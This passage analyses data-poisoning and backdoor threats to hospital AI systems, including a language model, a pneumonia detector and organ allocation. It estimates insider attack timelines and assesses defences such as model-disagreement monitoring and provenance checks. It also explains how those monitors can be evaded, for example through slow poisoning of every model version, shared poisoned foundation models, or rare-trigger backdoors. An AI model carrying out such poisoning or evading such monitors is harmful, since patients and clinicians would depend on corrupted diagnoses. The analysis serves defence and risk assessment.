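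The language model's rank is better supported than the detector's. An attacker could poison the language model within 50 days under all three assumptions, and 5% is about what Rando and Tramèr needed for a general backdoor. The detector's rank depends on the claim with the weakest support, that a few hundred poisoned images are enough in a dataset of a million.

An attack on one group of patients is a middle case, because it has to counteract that group's clean records. The lowest dose in Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment, scaled up to a million images, would be 2,300 changed labels. At five a day, that would take 460 working days, or nearly two years, which is slow but within the time that many people stay in a job.

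The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on dataset size. The insider can plant 1,250 records in a year, which is 2% of 62,500. For smaller datasets, the attack is feasible within a year even if success depends on the percentage of records poisoned rather than the number. A hospital that trains on 10,000 scans therefore doesn't need to settle which one matters, since 2% of its data is only 200 records, or 40 days' work.

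The figure of five a day is invented, and it affects the estimated times as much as the record count does. If the hospital trained on only 40% of the planted records, every estimate in the table would be two and a half times as long, though the order would stay the same. Ten insiders working together would cut 16 years to less than two. An analyst who can edit the exported labels might change 20,000 of them in an afternoon. For that attacker, the detector is as easy a target as the language model, so the hospital has to go back to ranking the systems by harm.

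The test is also of little use for assessing the pathology federation and the vendor's model, because their attackers don't have to plant records one at a time.

### Monitoring disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues' main proposal for detection is MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). Abtahi, Seoane and another colleague had introduced it in 2025 as a way to use the different biases of medical AI models.

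1. Several different models assess the same case. They may come from different vendors, use different designs, or be older versions of the current model.
2. The system shows staff where the models agree and disagree, instead of merging their answers into one.
3. The hospital records how often the models disagree during normal operation.
4. Staff investigate if disagreement rises well above that level, especially if it starts suddenly, affects one group of patients, or concentrates on one kind of decision.

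For the pneumonia detector, Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing the current version, the two before it, and models from other vendors. For organ allocation, they suggest comparing the AI with an established liver disease score and with clinicians' judgement. An attacker who poisons one hospital's data can't easily corrupt that comparison, because the liver score isn't trained on the hospital's records.

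The paper marks all of these set-ups as unvalidated. It does not assess how much computing they need or whether they would be feasible in a clinic, and it lists false alarms and the burden on clinicians as open questions.

A rough calculation shows why false alarms matter. Abtahi and colleagues say that expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. Suppose models disagree on 4%, and a hospital takes 100 X-rays a week from one group of patients, five of which show pneumonia. If poisoning makes the detector miss an extra one in ten pneumonia cases, average disagreements rise from 4 to 4.5 a week. Even if the hospital knew its normal rate exactly, it would need about 125 weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

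The alarm would work better if the hospital counted only the cases in which the new version reports a clear X-ray and all the others report pneumonia. If that cut the normal rate to 0.4% and still caught every extra miss, about 16 weeks would be enough.

Comparing models works only if some of them are unpoisoned. An insider who planted records slowly over two years could have affected all three versions of the detector. Models from different vendors may share a poisoned foundation model. A backdoor with a rare trigger causes no disagreement until the trigger appears in a patient's data.

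### Checking where records came from

A provenance check verifies which machine or person created a training record, for which patient, and who has changed it since. Abtahi and colleagues recommend such checks for several scenarios and note that hospital archives often lack them. The checks block some kinds of access but not others, so they would change a ranking based on how easy each attack is.

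The pneumonia detector would move down the risk ranking if the hospital matched every X-ray to an appointment, a scanner log and a signed report, because an invented image would fail the check. The insider would then have to alter real patients' scans, and would still need a way to change the labels. Comparing the exported labels with the original reports would also expose an analyst's edits, and 20,000 changed labels would be easier to find than 250.

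The organ allocation model would also move down the ranking if someone had kept a protected copy of the original decisions, because any old records that an insider rewrote would no longer match the copy.

The scribe scenario would hardly change, because the recruited patients really attend their appointments, so every note has a genuine origin. It would therefore rank above the pneumonia detector on ease of attack, although both are currently rated "high" priority. Its low confidence rating and the difficulty of organising hundreds of recruits would still count against it.

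Provenance checks would also do little to protect a hospital that buys a poisoned foundation model, because only the vendor can check the records used to train it. In the pathology federation, each institution would have to check its own records, and a compromised institution could falsely report no problems.
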